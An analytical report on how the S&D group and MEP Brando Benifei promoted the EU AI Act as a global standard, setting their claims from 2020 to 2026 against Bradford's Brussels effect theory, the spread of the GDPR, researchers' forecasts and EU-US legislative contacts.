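# The Socialists and Democrats, Brando Benifei and the EU AI Act as a global standard

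## How the claim began: data protection as the model, 2020 to 2022

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the centre-left group in the European Parliament, the elected chamber that makes EU law jointly with the governments of the member states. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the Parliament's co-rapporteurs for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. They drafted the Parliament's position, sought a majority for it and negotiated the final text with the member states. Benifei represented the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, and Tudorache the committee on civil liberties. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that Benifei became co-chair of the Parliament's group monitoring the law's implementation after its adoption in 2024.

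Benifei and his group hoped the AI Act would set a standard for the world, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, had done. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the AI Act regulates and how the GDPR spread.

### What the AI Act covers and whom it reaches

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and set stricter rules for riskier uses. Writing for FEPS (2021), a European centre-left think tank, Benifei described four tiers. The Act would ban some uses, including subliminal manipulation and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). High-risk systems, such as surgical robots or software that helps decide on social benefits and dismissals, would have to meet strict requirements on data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight. Chatbots would have to meet transparency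 requirements. Low-risk uses, such as managing large volumes of non-personal data, would have the lightest obligations.

The 2024 law kept the risk-based approach but changed its emphasis. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, counts 44 of its 113 articles on high-risk systems and one on the bans, while the two lower tiers have more or less merged. The high-risk list covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added a category for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. The obligations apply in stages, and a 2026 amendment postponed some of them.

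The AI Act takes the form of product safety law. The maker of a high-risk system checks it against the requirements, affixes the CE mark, and may then sell it across the EU, where national authorities monitor products on the market. The requirements apply to any high-risk system sold in the EU, wherever its maker is based. A Californian company that offers CV-screening software to employers in Milan has to meet the same requirements as an Italian competitor, but the law does not cover its sales in Texas. The penalties in the 2021 proposal were large enough to concern a foreign company's board. DW's *EU unveils AI rules, seeking global standards* (2021) gives the maximum as 6% of global turnover or €30 million.

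So far the Act only sets conditions for entering the EU market, which is not enough for it to govern what happens in Texas.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012). She argues that EU rules spread without treaties or the consent of other governments because companies apply them abroad for their own commercial reasons. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version, sets out five conditions for this to happen.

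1. The market has to be large. A foreign producer adapts when access to European customers is worth more than the cost of adapting. EU rules on recycling old cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, and had hardly any effect on American ones, who sold virtually no cars in Europe.
2. The regulator needs capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out.
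3. The rules have to be strict. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so the strictest regulator sets the pace.
4. The target must be unable to leave. European consumers stay in Europe however demanding the rules become. Capital does not, which is why a tax on financial transactions would push trading to other centres.
5. Splitting the product by region must be impossible or too expensive. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

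With the first four conditions in place, the EU can regulate foreign companies' dealings with Europe, but only non-divisibility turns the European rule into a global one. The obstacle to dividing markets can be legal, economic or technical. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not legally go ahead anywhere, though American authorities had cleared it. Dow Chemical brought its entire production into line with EU chemicals law for economic reasons. Bradford's technical example is Google, which found it hard to isolate its European data and so adjusted its operations worldwide. She cautions that a company that cannot separate its markets today has every incentive to invent a way of doing so, which matters a good deal for software. Where separating markets costs little, as with region-coded DVDs or working hours, the EU gets compliance only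 inside Europe.

Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies applying an EU rule worldwide although only the EU requires it. The de jure effect, in which other countries write the rule into their own law, may follow. Exporters that have already paid for compliance lobby at home for the same rule so that domestic rivals bear the cost too. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added that countries also copy EU statutes because they are detailed, exist in many languages, and save a country with few specialists the trouble of drafting its own. But her theory doesn't require other countries to adopt the rule. American food safety, antitrust and privacy law stayed different while American exporters followed European rules.

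In Bradford's account, the Brussels effect was for most of its history a by-product of rules the EU wrote to build its own internal market. The politicians who promised a world standard for AI were trying to produce the effect on purpose.

### How the GDPR spread

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Four days earlier, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the regulation's core rights to its consumer customers worldwide, allowing them to learn what data the company holds on them, correct it, delete it and take it elsewhere. More than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects. This is one of the clearest examples of the de facto effect. The law also encouraged this outcome by requiring "privacy by design". Bradford argues that companies that build in data protection from the start increasingly end up with a single design for all markets.

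Facebook, by contrast, moved most of its users outside the GDPR's reach. Its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which would have put almost 1.9 billion people under the GDPR. *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, a Reuters story published in The Irish Times in April 2018, revealed that the company was rewriting its terms so that only Europeans kept the Irish contract. Facebook promised everyone the same privacy controls, but the researcher Michael Veale pointed out that the other 1.5 billion users would lose the option of complaining to the Irish regulator or going to an Irish court. LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, moved its non-European users to an American contract in the same weeks. Privacy controls thus spread beyond Europe as a voluntary offer that companies could withdraw at any time, while the enforceable right,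 backed by fines of up to 4% of global turnover, stayed in Europe.

Many countries have drawn on the GDPR for their own privacy laws. CEPA, a think tank that tracks the law's spread country by country, lists Kenya's act of 2019 and Sri Lanka's of 2022 as modelled on the GDPR, and notes that Brazilians cited it as a model when they drafted their law of 2018. Japan and South Korea revised older laws after the GDPR. California passed a privacy act in 2018, but the United States still has no federal one. Some of the laws modelled on the GDPR lack a working regulator. Egypt has none, and Indonesia had not set up its supervisory body by mid-2025. Not every privacy law since the GDPR can be attributed to it. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, dates the first national one to Sweden in 1973 and finds that an average of 3.3 new countries a year have adopted one since then, rising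 to 5.4 a year since 2020.

Countries copied the GDPR partly because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges "adequate". A government that adopts similar rules can therefore make it easier for its exporters to receive data from the EU. South Korea's 2020 reform earned it such a ruling. The AI Act offers no obvious counterpart to this incentive because it applies to products, not to countries' laws. A Brazilian developer selling in the EU must comply with it whether or not Brazil has an AI law, and gains little in Europe if Brazil copies the Act. The remaining reasons to copy it, lobbying by exporters and imitation, are weaker.

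### What "a world standard" can mean

Politicians who said that the AI Act would set a global standard could have meant any of four things, and they seldom specified which.

- The law came first. This is a question of dates. It is also less important than it sounds, because the GDPR spread widely without being the first privacy law, or even the first European one.
- The law binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. This follows from its text, and the only doubt is about enforcement.
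- Other countries will copy it. Foreign statutes with the same structure would be evidence, ideally with drafters who acknowledge the debt.
- It becomes the world's norm. For this, companies would have to build to the European rule for customers everywhere, or enough governments would have to adopt it that the remaining differences hardly mattered.

Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and proof of an easier one is no proof of a harder one.

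### The early statements

The group was making the claim before there was a bill. S&D Group's *AI and ethics*, a web page from about early 2020, called an ethical framework "Europe's chance to set global standards". In October 2020 the Parliament voted on a report asking the Commission for binding rules on AI ethics. Its rapporteur, Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the group, wanted such rules to make the EU a world leader in the field. After the vote in the legal affairs committee, his German colleague Tiemo Wölken described the report, in S&D Group's *S&Ds: With binding standards on ethics*, as a first step towards making the EU "yet again set the example worldwide". "Yet again" implied an earlier example, which Wölken did not name. Both repeated the message for the plenary debate, in S&D Group's *S&Ds: Now is the time to set the rules of the game*, before the final vote on 20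 October.

The group made a fuller argument in November 2020, when it published its priorities for the Parliament's new special committee on AI. S&D Group's *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2020) urged the EU to use its reputation as a "regulator of excellence" and be the "first mover". It proposed European certificates of ethical compliance, partly to promote European standards abroad, and called for close work with democratic partners so that authoritarian states would not shape international norms. Much of this is diplomacy, which Bradford's mechanism does not require, so the group evidently did not intend to rely on the market alone.

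The Socialists and Democrats were not alone in wanting EU rules on AI to become a global standard. Their main rival, the centre-right EPP Group, published a statement titled *Europe must set global standards on artificial intelligence*. When the Commission presented its proposal in April 2021, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms", DW reported. The EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu, went further in *The European Commission proposes rules and actions for excellence and trust*, stating that the framework "sets a global standard", although nobody had yet voted on the draft. Christian Borggreen of the technology lobby CCIA objected that rules alone would not make the EU a leader in AI. In *No Big Brother in Europe!*, the S&D Group asked for a law at least as groundbreaking as the GDPR.

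Benifei made the comparison explicit in an article for FEPS published on 7 May 2021. As with the GDPR, he wrote, Europe had a "unique opportunity to set a world standard" for trustworthy AI. He considered this urgent because authoritarian regimes were already "setting their own, illiberal standards". He also observed that the rules would apply to every developer targeting the EU market, including companies from outside it. He raised this as a concern rather than as an argument for global influence, because foreign developers might not share European values and the proposal let them assess their own compliance.

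That complaint targeted Article 43, which let the makers of many high-risk systems assess themselves instead of going to an outside body. Benifei's main example was software that monitors workers, including the time they spend at a screen when working from home or the emotions in their voices on calls. If a company could affix the CE mark itself, he argued, overburdened national inspectors would discover violations only after the damage was done. In Bradford's terms, he was warning that the proposal was short on strictness and regulatory capacity, two of the conditions for any world standard. The objection largely failed. Crum describes the final law's high-risk regime as essentially one of self-certification.

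The Parliament's committees then fought for months over the bill, until the Parliament's leadership gave it jointly to Benifei's and Tudorache's committees on 1 December 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) includes statements from both men before the first joint meeting. Tudorache called the Act "the first of its kind worldwide" and spoke of leading by example. Benifei spoke about safe systems "entering the EU single market" and the trust of European citizens, but did not mention the rest of the world.

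In March 2022 the special committee adopted its final report, drafted under the lead of Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat, by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, the committee warned that the EU had fallen behind in technology, that others, often undemocratic, might therefore write the standards, and that the EU needed to act as a global standard-setter. Benifei returned to the subject when the full Parliament adopted the report in May, saying in S&D Group's *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans* that the EU should lead the global debate on AI and work on "settling global standards". This was more modest than the 2021 claim, since the EU could lead a debate and help settle standards without its own law becoming the standard.

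In the same month the two co-rapporteurs presented their draft report on the Act. It mainly extended the list of high-risk systems, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. This answered some of Benifei's worries about gaps in protection, but its effect on the ambition to set a global standard was harder to predict. In Bradford's theory, a stricter rule is more likely to exceed what other countries require, but it also gives companies more reason to build one product for Europe and another for everybody else.

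## From the letter to Biden to the final vote, 2023 to 2024

### The letter of April 2023

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. Tudorache and Benifei headed the list of signatories. The other ten were negotiating the AI Act for their political groups or had drafted another committee's opinion on it. The twelve came from five groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. Only Benifei and Petar Vitanov were Socialists and Democrats.

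The signatories wrote that the Act would cover the entire EU market and "could serve as a blueprint" for regulation elsewhere, including in places with different regulatory traditions. They did not predict how companies would behave outside Europe, and they acknowledged that they still had to finish negotiating the bill.

ChatGPT had exposed a gap in that bill. The Commission's proposal rated an AI system by its intended use, and a large language model has no single intended use. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, give the example of a public body that builds a service for answering citizens on top of ChatGPT. Under the original draft, whoever adapted the model would have counted as the provider and would have had to meet the technical requirements, perhaps without being able to change the model. The model's developer could change it, but would seldom have considered every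 risk of that use. The signatories therefore promised to add rules to the Act itself for foundation models, as people then called general-purpose AI models.

They were also reacting to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had just called for a six-month moratorium on developing powerful AI. The members shared some of its concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements". Benifei took a similar position that summer, saying, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*).

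The letter's most concrete request was that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden convene a summit to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. The signatories wanted the leaders of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and American officials, to settle an agenda at their next meeting. They called the involvement of the European Parliament and the US Congress "critical" for turning principles into regulation. Like the Socialists and Democrats in 2020, the signatories were counting on diplomacy as well as the European market.

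Britain convened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, supported its declaration. The summit's subject resembled what the twelve members had asked for seven months earlier, but whether their letter played any part in Britain's decision remains an open question.

### The votes of May and June 2023

On 11 May the two lead committees adopted the Parliament's draft position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. It included the promised rules, which would require developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Benifei listed several aims for the law, the last of which was to "steer the political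 debate on AI at the global level". He had said much the same a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

When the full Parliament debated the text on 13 June, Benifei opened by telling his colleagues, in Italian, that the whole world was watching them. In the transcript, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), he also describes intense exchanges with legislators around the world in search of common approaches. He welcomed voluntary codes, provided nobody treated them as a replacement for binding rules. The two commissioners present were bolder. Margrethe Vestager saw a chance "to put a big line under the Brussels effect", and Thierry Breton thought the EU could probably establish a world norm step by step.

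The Parliament adopted its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Just before the vote, according to the European Parliament's *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), Benifei spoke of giving "a clear message to the rest of the world" on how to regulate AI. Tudorache told the chamber that 300 media outlets around the world had covered the committee vote, 99.6% of them favourably. Afterwards Benifei said the Parliament had prepared the way for a dialogue already begun with other countries, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Tudorache predicted the Act would "set the tone worldwide", in a Parliament statement that the Bulgarian business association BIA republished as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*.

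In S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Benifei repeated that "the whole world is watching us" and called ChatGPT a wake-up call, but he didn't claim that other countries would copy the law. The rest of the statement concerned rights inside Europe, above all facial recognition, predictive policing and the role of trade unions. In his own article on the vote, The Progressive Post's *Tightening the guardrails for AI*, he called the first comprehensive AI law in the world a historic goal and again didn't discuss whether anyone would copy it.

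### Washington and New York, autumn 2023

Meanwhile, the Commission was pursuing what it called a "global deal for AI". In July, MEPs asked to take part in that work, Agence Europe reported in *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*.

Tudorache took the case to Washington in September. He met members of Congress and officials from the White House and the State Department, and told Axios, an American news outlet, that he had found "a driving energy in Congress" that he had never seen there. On earlier trips, he said, people on Capitol Hill had not always understood him. He thought the Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was having the conversations Europeans had held three years before.

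Schumer had said the EU moved too fast. Tudorache replied that American rules would probably end up "not very different from ours", though Congress might legislate sector by sector instead of writing one law for all sectors, as the EU had. He did not think the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies would be enough. He pointed to social media, where the EU had relied on a code of conduct against disinformation and concluded after six or seven years that voluntary compliance achieved nothing.

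Benifei had presented the GDPR as a model in 2021. In Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation*, Tudorache treated it as a warning because it had left Europe and the United States with conflicting approaches to privacy. He wanted the two to converge on AI, which would require agreement from American lawmakers as well as pressure on American companies.

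That month Benifei was pressing EU governments to compromise, with biometric surveillance and copyright as the hardest points (Reuters, *EU lawmaker Benifei urges the bloc's countries to compromise on AI rules*, 2023). He also spoke to American audiences that year. In July he explained the Act in an interview with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank (*What's the significance of the EU's AI Act?*, 2023), and in November he appeared at a Reuters conference in New York. Neither was a meeting with legislators, and he hadn't named the foreign legislators he mentioned to the Parliament in June. His documented visits to Congress came later.

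In New York he made his strongest claim of the period. Reuters' *EU AI Act to serve as blueprint for global rules, Benifei says* reports that he expected countries around the world to be able to use the Act as a blueprint for their own legislation, whereas in April he and his colleagues had written only that it "could" become one. But he added that other countries might apply its risk framework in a format "less mandatory than the EU one". He noted that the Act had much in common with the voluntary commitments made in the United States and elsewhere, except that Europe "put it in a law". He thought shared categories would give governments a common alphabet for harder problems, such as the use of AI as a weapon.

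This makes the claim easier to satisfy. A country that sorts AI uses into the EU's risk tiers and leaves compliance to companies would count as following the blueprint, even though its rules would lack the binding force that Benifei had defended in June as indispensable in Europe. Tudorache had made a more demanding prediction in Washington, that American rules would be close to the European ones.

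### The deal and the final vote

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached agreement in December 2023, and the Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Both times, the Socialists and Democrats presented the law as the first of its kind and a victory for rights. S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (December) and *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds* (March) contain no predictions about other countries. In statements the European Parliament published after the final vote, Benifei called the Act "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence" and spoke about workers, citizens and banned practices.

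Others went much further. Brussels Signal's *'Digital enforcer' Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* quotes a post by the liberal Renew group, to which Tudorache belonged, saying that "our AI Act sets the global norms", and one by Breton saying that Europe was "NOW a global standard-setter in AI". Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, spoke of Europe's ability to "set the tone worldwide", according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). Tudorache was more careful than his group. In a statement that Renew Europe (2024) published the same day, he urged the EU to use its diplomatic and political weight "to promote the European model of AI governance worldwide", which implies that the model did not yet set the global norms.

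Benifei had not given up the idea, despite the group's silence. He had talked about a blueprint in New York a month before the December deal. After the Act entered into force in August 2024, he gave a conference talk whose abstract lists the chance to "establish global standards for ethical AI" among the law's opportunities. The group was probably silent because of its audience. Its statements were for European voters three months before an election, or for people following a hard negotiation, and protecting workers was a better argument for them than influence abroad.

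### What researchers expected

By the final vote, researchers had been forecasting the law's influence abroad for almost two years. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought it likely that companies would apply parts of the Act outside Europe and that other countries would copy parts of it. Their argument about companies builds on Bradford's condition of non-divisibility. A developer that wants to sell a compliant version in Europe and a cheaper one elsewhere may have to split the product early in development and maintain two sets of technology. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, which would leave most AI products outside the strictest rules.

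Siegmann and Anderljung gave four reasons why governments might copy the Act. A government may think the rules are good, or the EU may promote them in international bodies. A government may also find a similar law easier to introduce because its companies already comply with the EU's, and the EU can offer rewards through trade rules. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act because it had often borrowed from EU law, though they doubted that China would protect individuals against the state's use of AI.

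Alex Engler was more sceptical. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), he asked how easily each kind of system can be divided by region. LinkedIn recommends job candidates using data from its entire network, so it can hardly run a separate European model. It would therefore have good reason to resist conflicting laws elsewhere. A developer of CV-screening software already builds different models for different employers and languages. It would probably follow the Act for customers in Milan and choose which of its rules to follow for customers in Texas. Automatic logs cost little once built, while human oversight costs money for every system.

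| Type of system or rule | Siegmann and Anderljung: will companies apply the rule abroad? | Engler for Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Particularly likely for medical devices | Yes, though foreign companies and governments will help write the standards |
| Software for managing staff | Particularly likely for some systems | Unclear: vendors may comply everywhere or charge more for use in Europe |
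| Government uses | Less likely | No, at most an inspiration |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | A modest chance | Likely on websites, less so in apps made for one country |
| Banned practices | A small chance | Mostly confined to the EU |

Both forecasts predict a patchwork, so they differ less than their conclusions suggest. EU lawmakers had cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly. Engler argued from his forecast that the likely benefits of moving first didn't justify the hurry, and he advised the EU to work with other governments instead.

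Both forecasts predate ChatGPT, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for foundation models and that developers might build to European requirements so that their customers' products would comply. Almada and Radu, writing when the final compromise was known, considered these models one of the strongest cases for a Brussels effect. Few companies can afford to train them, many smaller ones build on them, and a separate European version could cost even a large developer more than complying worldwide. Like Engler, they expected the bans to have little effect abroad, because a company can go on selling a prohibited system wherever it remains legal.

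### Rights in a product safety law

Almada and Radu worried most that the Act would succeed abroad. The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and protecting fundamental rights is not, by itself, a basis for EU legislation. The Commission therefore relied on the EU's power to regulate the internal market and drafted the Act as product safety law. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted text accordingly lists the functioning of the internal market as the Act's first purpose.

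Product safety law treats a risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. This works for a lift or a pacemaker, but Almada and Radu argued that it works less well for harms that are hard to quantify, or for many small intrusions that become serious only in combination. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide what they mean in software. Customers abroad may take conformity with European standards as proof that a system respects rights. Countries without the EU's legal constraints could write something better, but those with few specialists may copy the Act along with its weaknesses. Almada and Radu thought such copying less likely than companies spreading the Act's rules abroad. They also criticised the Commission for pushing a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights towards the Act's approach, since the treaty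 could have filled some of the gaps.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Socialists and Democrats claimed credit for in December 2023, was a possible answer to Almada and Radu's objection. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to identify the people the system could affect and the risks in that particular setting, and to plan how to reduce them. Benifei wrote in The Progressive Post that this duty falls on the user because only the user knows the context and the people concerned. The assessment therefore meets part of the objection, since it covers harms that the manufacturer can't see.

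The requirement to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment is narrower than the S&D Group suggested in December 2023, when it said that "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to do one. Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024 limits the duty mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI is exempt.

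Other protections had shrunk since June 2023. The Parliament had then wanted employers to seek an agreement with trade unions before using AI at work, but the final law only requires them to inform workers and their representatives. The full ban on live facial recognition in public places now had exceptions for the police, and the ban on emotion recognition still covered workplaces and schools but no longer borders or law enforcement. Benifei nevertheless said in March 2024 that the group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions". Brussels Signal reported that Amnesty International called the law a failure, and the Left group complained that the EU had weakened it "in a rush to have the first-ever AI regulation".

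The impact assessment is also limited as a world standard because it is a duty of the customer. A company that builds one product for all markets sells it abroad with the European documentation, logs and security features, but an American bank that buys the same credit-scoring software doesn't have to assess its impact unless American legislators require it.

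## Benifei and his group in Washington, 2024 to 2026

In the parliamentary term that began in 2024, Benifei became chair of the Delegation for relations with the United States, the European Parliament's official body for contacts with Congress. The post gave him a standing reason to visit Congress, whose involvement he and his colleagues had called "critical" in their letter of April 2023. In April 2024 the Biden administration and the EU reaffirmed a "risk-based approach" to AI in the *US-EU Joint Statement Trade and Technology Council*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative. American policy changed after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November.

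### What the delegation can do

The delegation's most formal meetings take place in the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, which dates from 1999. The European Parliament's *MEPs travel to Washington DC to discuss transatlantic relations with US counterparts* calls it a forum for strengthening relations with Congress. Meetings last two days and usually produce a non-binding joint statement. Seven members of the House of Representatives attended the June 2025 meeting, and they could not commit the other 428 members, the Senate or the president. The Europeans cannot commit the EU either, because changing EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the full Parliament and the member states.

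Benifei has more leverage on the Parliament's trade committee, where he coordinates his group's members. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to annex Greenland. Benifei said the committee would freeze its vote on the EU-US trade deal, Kroet reported for Euronews. The committee could withhold a vote that Washington wanted, whereas the delegation has nothing comparable to offer or refuse on American AI law.

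The first Dialogue after Trump's victory took place on 8 and 9 November 2024 in Fort Worth, Texas. In the joint statement, which Sophie Wilmès, the delegation's Belgian vice-president, reproduced in *89th Transatlantic Legislators Dialogue*, both sides committed themselves to "human-centric" AI that preserves human rights and democratic values. They also wanted to use AI against cyberattacks and to train more specialists. The EU and Benifei's group use "human-centric" to describe their own approach, so the Americans had accepted some European vocabulary. But the statement does not mention the AI Act, risk tiers or any duty for a company, so it did not commit the Americans to supporting any part of the European law.

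### Tariffs come first

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Benifei told the Parliament that Europe should be open to dialogue but "must demand respect" (Eunews, 2025). In April, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, he led five MEPs to Washington for three days. The group included David McAllister and Bernd Lange, the chairs of the Parliament's foreign affairs and trade committees. Their programme included meetings with the House committee on strategic competition with China, the new leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, members of the House EU Caucus, State Department officials, think tanks and the US Chamber of Commerce. The official notice listed Ukraine, trade, NATO and China among the expected topics, but not AI.

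European technology rules came up anyway. Benifei described the visit in an Agence Europe interview by Marchal, *In Washington, more and more players are grasping importance of an agreement*. He said the average American lawmaker, "with some notable exceptions", thought the EU had been protectionist or aggressive towards American technology companies, while the average European thought the EU had let them do whatever they wanted. Measures against American digital services would therefore be popular in Europe, he said, and he had told his hosts they were "on the table" if the tariff talks failed.

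This was a poor setting for recommending the AI Act. The legislators who would have to copy it already suspected that European technology rules were trade policy, and Benifei was now telling them that Europe might act against American digital services in a trade dispute. Such a countermeasure would be legally separate from the AI Act, since it would respond to tariffs and the Act also applies to European companies, but a sceptical congressman had little reason to dwell on the difference.

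The next Legislators' Dialogue, in Warsaw on 14 and 15 June 2025, also opened with trade. *Stressing why strong transatlantic ties matter in Warsaw* (2025), by AmCham EU, the lobby for American companies in Brussels, reports that the first working session dealt with how to preserve transatlantic trade and investment. Eleven MEPs and seven House members attended the dialogue, which Benifei co-chaired with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, according to European Parliament (2026).

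The Socialists and Democrats made a more partisan visit in 2025. Their president, Iratxe García, spent four days in Washington with two of the group's vice-presidents and Benifei. They met Bernie Sanders, Nancy Pelosi, World Bank executive director Nathalie Francken and staff from several think tanks. García wanted an alliance of progressives on both sides of the Atlantic and firmness in the tariff talks. In S&D Group's *Iratxe García*, she mentions AI once, between climate change and geopolitical tensions in a list of global challenges. Sanders and Pelosi were in the minority in their chambers, so even their full support would not have brought a European-style AI law closer to passing.

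### "Everywhere in the world"

Benifei made his most ambitious argument of these years in Washington in September 2025, when RegulatingAI hosted him before an audience of policy specialists, executives and technologists. Its press release (RegulatingAI, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Act sets rules for products entering the European market and therefore "regulates the developers everywhere in the world". He named the United States, China, Japan and the EU, and continued, "so that together we set global standards for safe and trustworthy AI".

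The first part supports the claim that the Act binds foreign companies selling in Europe, but the Act doesn't cover what those companies sell elsewhere. Mukherjee reports that Benifei was more exact on the same host's podcast, where he said the Act applies to all developers and providers that want to put their products on the European market.

The second part, about setting global standards together, is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow from the first. In the quoted remarks, Benifei doesn't explain why companies should apply the Act outside Europe or why other legislatures should copy it. The press release adds that European rules will "inevitably shape the choices of developers worldwide", but this is the host's paraphrase.

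Two of his colleagues made a similar argument about the EU's digital laws in general. In *No surrender to tech oligarchs*, Agius Saliba and Ballarín Cereza wrote that Europe's strength was its market of more than 440 million consumers, and that foreign companies that wanted to profit from them had to obey European law. This is Bradford's first condition, a large market, and it gives Europe a way to enforce its rules at home even if the US government objects. The S&D Group used the title's slogan when it warned that weakening those laws would send the wrong message to the United States.

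Benifei also accepted in Washington that the rules might have drawbacks, saying he was happy "to be less competitive on something" if Europe could protect certain values in return. Many European voters would probably agree, but for an American legislator who regards AI as a race with China, his statement was close to an argument against the Act.

### State legislators and the meetings of 2026

Other Europeans were meanwhile talking to legislators from the American states. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, took Doug Fiefia of Utah, a Republican, and the Democrats Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts to Paris and Brussels. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* says they met members of the European Parliament but does not say which ones. It found that agreement was most likely on protecting children and on "redlines",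 uses of AI that nobody should permit. One of its examples is social scoring, which the AI Act bans.

The visit also changed how the Americans saw Europe. They had expected officials intent on heavy regulation, but many of those they met supported the Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws, including parts of the AI Act. That may have made European policy look more reasonable to them, but they had also come to study the Act just as the Commission was proposing to loosen it.

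Benifei's delegation discussed AI with Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, at the European Parliament on 28 January 2026. The Parliament lists "AI and EU digital regulation" among the subjects, along with security, defence and trade. This is the clearest record of the delegation discussing AI with an American official since Trump's return, but Puzder represents the president and has no vote in Congress.

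On 18 March Benifei began a two-day visit to Washington with the foreign affairs committee's rapporteur on the United States. They met members of Congress, the US Trade Representative, business leaders and think tanks, and visited the Supreme Court. The European Parliament's *Delegation visit to Washington D.C. to meet Congress Members and stakeholders* (2026) lists Ukraine, the Middle East, trade and critical raw materials, "among others", as subjects. They may also have discussed AI, but it isn't listed.

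The next Legislators' Dialogue took place in Nicosia on 19 and 20 June. Moran came with another Republican, Craig Goldman, and the Democrats Jim Costa and Brendan Boyle, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides meets US lawmakers to discuss strategic ties and regional developments* (2026). Two right-wing members of the European delegation welcomed the joint statement in the ECR Group's *ECR MEPs Kanko and Mularczyk*. They highlighted its commitments on foreign interference, the Middle East, economic security and raw materials, and did not mention AI.

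This order of priorities is understandable given the tariffs and two wars. But Benifei's chairmanship had looked like an opportunity to promote the AI Act in Congress, and he spent most of it on other business.

### The American case against European rules

The Trump administration objects to European digital rules on several grounds, only some of which concern the AI Act. One objection is that the rules are discriminatory. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. Echikson and Bologa (2026) report in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* that Trump called the fines "illegal" and "highly discriminatory". He threatened to impose tariffs unless the EU reversed the fines, and spoke of opening a Section 301 investigation, the procedure by which the United States can answer unfair foreign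 trade practices with tariffs.

Another is free speech. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by chairman Jim Jordan, held hearings on "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". They argued that European digital laws lead to censorship, including of Americans. The committee's Democrats replied that European governments have legitimate reasons to regulate illegal content. This quarrel is mainly about social media, and most of the AI Act has little to do with it. But the same institutions wrote the Act, and an American who thinks they censor and overcharge American companies is unlikely to take it as a model.

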